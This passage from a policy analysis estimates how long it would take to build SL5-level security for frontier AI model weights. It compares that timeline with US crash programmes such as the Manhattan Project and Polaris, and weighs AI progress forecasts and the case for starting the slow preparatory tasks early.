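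These measures would stop many criminals and insiders and make a state's attacks slower and more expensive. They could also make people feel safe enough to postpone the remaining work. A government that pays for interim protection should therefore make the money conditional on progress on the slow tasks, such as a signed agreement with a chip maker.

### How crash programmes compare

The United States has sometimes done very large things quickly.

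| Programme | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon building | September 1941, groundbreaking | January 1943, completion | 16 months |
| Manhattan Project | August 1942, the Army sets up its organisation | July 1945, first test | 35 months |
| Polaris submarine missile | November 1955, the Navy sets up its special office | November 1960, first patrol | 5 years |
| Apollo | May 1961, President Kennedy's speech | July 1969, first landing | 8 years 2 months |
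| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020, announcement | December 2020, first vaccine authorised | 7 months |

The 45 months in the example, from January 2027 to October 2030, would be longer than the Manhattan Project took and shorter than Polaris took. October 2030 therefore looks possible for a programme with a president's full support. An ordinary programme would probably take longer. People remember these five programmes because they succeeded, so they may not be typical.

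Operation Warp Speed and the Manhattan Project also had advantages that an SL5 programme might lack. Operation Warp Speed paid companies to produce vaccines before trials had shown that they worked, the same gamble as ordering transformers before a design is finished. But it built on years of earlier research. An SL5 programme would also need advanced chips, and extra money cannot speed up their production much. The Manhattan Project could take over land, materials and scientists in wartime. It met its goal in under three years, but Soviet spies stole the design, so its speed is a poor guide to how long it takes to build something secure.

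Polaris is the most useful comparison. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Navy brought the first patrol forward by accepting a missile with a shorter range, and improved the range in later versions. An AI company could similarly open a site with existing chips and replace them when better ones arrived. The Polaris office also helped invent the charts from which modern critical-path planning developed. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky later concluded that the charts did more to keep outsiders from interfering than to speed up the missile, which is a reason to be cautious about schedules like the one above.

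Two American security projects went much worse. Construction of a new embassy in Moscow began in 1979, but the Americans stopped work in 1985 after finding listening devices built into the structure. They replaced the top floors, using American workers, and the building opened in 2000. After the theft of the government's personnel files in 2015, the Pentagon took on building a new computer system for vetting. It planned to finish in 2019, but the system was still incomplete in 2025. Both projects resemble the work that SL5 requires more closely than a Moon landing does, although neither was a crash programme.

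### How fast AI is moving

In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues cite two company forecasts. OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive thought AI might be only one or two years from the point where it "autonomously builds the next" generation, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Companies have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and the forecasts could easily be wrong by years. If they are right, even a site with existing chips would open more than a year too late.

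The Institute for Security and Technology also concluded that, by default, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Thiergart said in 2025 that the necessary work should happen within one to two years and that the effort was "probably about three years late". Arnold (2025) wrote in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve over months.

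The harm from a late opening depends partly on how long a stolen model stays valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, and estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within 6 to 24 months, according to The Decoder. On that estimate, a thief who took the model that month would have had an advantage over the general public until some time between October 2026 and April 2028. A site that opens in October 2029 would be too late even for the later date. A programme that starts in January 2027 can therefore protect few, if any, of the models that exist when it starts, and its purpose is to protect their successors.

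This is somewhat reassuring, since most of what a thief takes before the site opens will soon be out of date. It is much less reassuring once AI can do research, because a thief with enough chips could then use the stolen model to build a better one, and the advantage might grow instead of fading. The first model capable of this may be the one a company most needs to protect, and the companies themselves forecast that it will arrive before the site opens.

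Thiergart gives another reason for protection that applies even if rivals have caught up and have little left to steal. Two countries that are level in a race to automate research each have a strong motive to sabotage the other, and a company that lost weeks or months then might never make up the time. A site that can resist sabotage stays useful for as long as the race continues, even though stolen weights lose value over time.

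### Whether to start now

The case for starting now is strongest for the slow, cheap tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that early design work costs $1 billion and brings protection forward by a year, and that there is a one in four chance the country will need SL5 by then. Starting early is worth it if that year of protection, if it is needed, would be worth more than $4 billion. In the earlier invented example, cutting the risk of theft by ten percentage points was worth $5 billion to the country. Most of the tens of billions for a full programme would go on construction and equipment, which the government could still cancel after the first year.

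The argument applies better to preparation than to full protection. Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that started spending that much years before it had to would fall behind, and might no longer have the leading model when the site was ready.

One argument for waiting is that little is settled. The SL5 draft is version 0.1 and covers only the tasks with long lead times. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* reports that NIST's guidance on AI data centres was still an initial public draft in August 2026. The agenda for a NIST workshop that July (NIST, 2026) included talks on both the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3, so specialists were still discussing how to define a level two steps lower. The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about limiting outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and others thought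 ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. And if encrypted cables between cities are too weak, a company that has built protected offices in San Francisco and a data centre in the desert will have built one of them in the wrong place.

These are good reasons not to start building a full-scale site in 2027, but they don't justify delaying work that almost any design will need, such as vetting staff, securing electricity or building a pilot. Engineers would use the pilot to settle many of the open questions. Chips are the hardest case, because their requirements may change but a company that waits for a final standard could miss a whole generation of them. Some features, such as memory that the host computer cannot read, would be useful under nearly any standard. It seems better to ask for somewhat imperfect features in 2027 than for perfect ones in 2029.

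A few of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Other people conclude from AI forecasts that the decisive years will be over before the first site opens. If either group is right, a company's best security engineers would do more good by finishing SL3 and SL4 than by preparing for SL5.

This objection is a serious one where the two efforts compete for the same people, and a company that has not yet reached SL3 should have its own security team work on reaching it first. But the slowest SL5 tasks mostly occupy others, such as chip designers, builders and government investigators. An incomplete defence can also help. Ladish argued that advanced states can break into almost any target but have to choose among them, because each operation is expensive and may expose a secret software flaw that costs millions of dollars to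 replace. A site that stops nine attempts in ten would not meet SL5, though it might still deter all but one or two states.

A government that believed the pessimists about the schedule but still thought the threat serious could also delay the most dangerous models until the protection was ready, instead of trying to finish the protection sooner. For a site with existing chips and a model that would otherwise appear in early 2028, that means a delay of more than a year and a half. Few companies would accept this voluntarily, and rivals abroad would not have to wait. The length of the delay is a reason to start the slow tasks early, because each month saved on the critical path would shorten it by a month.
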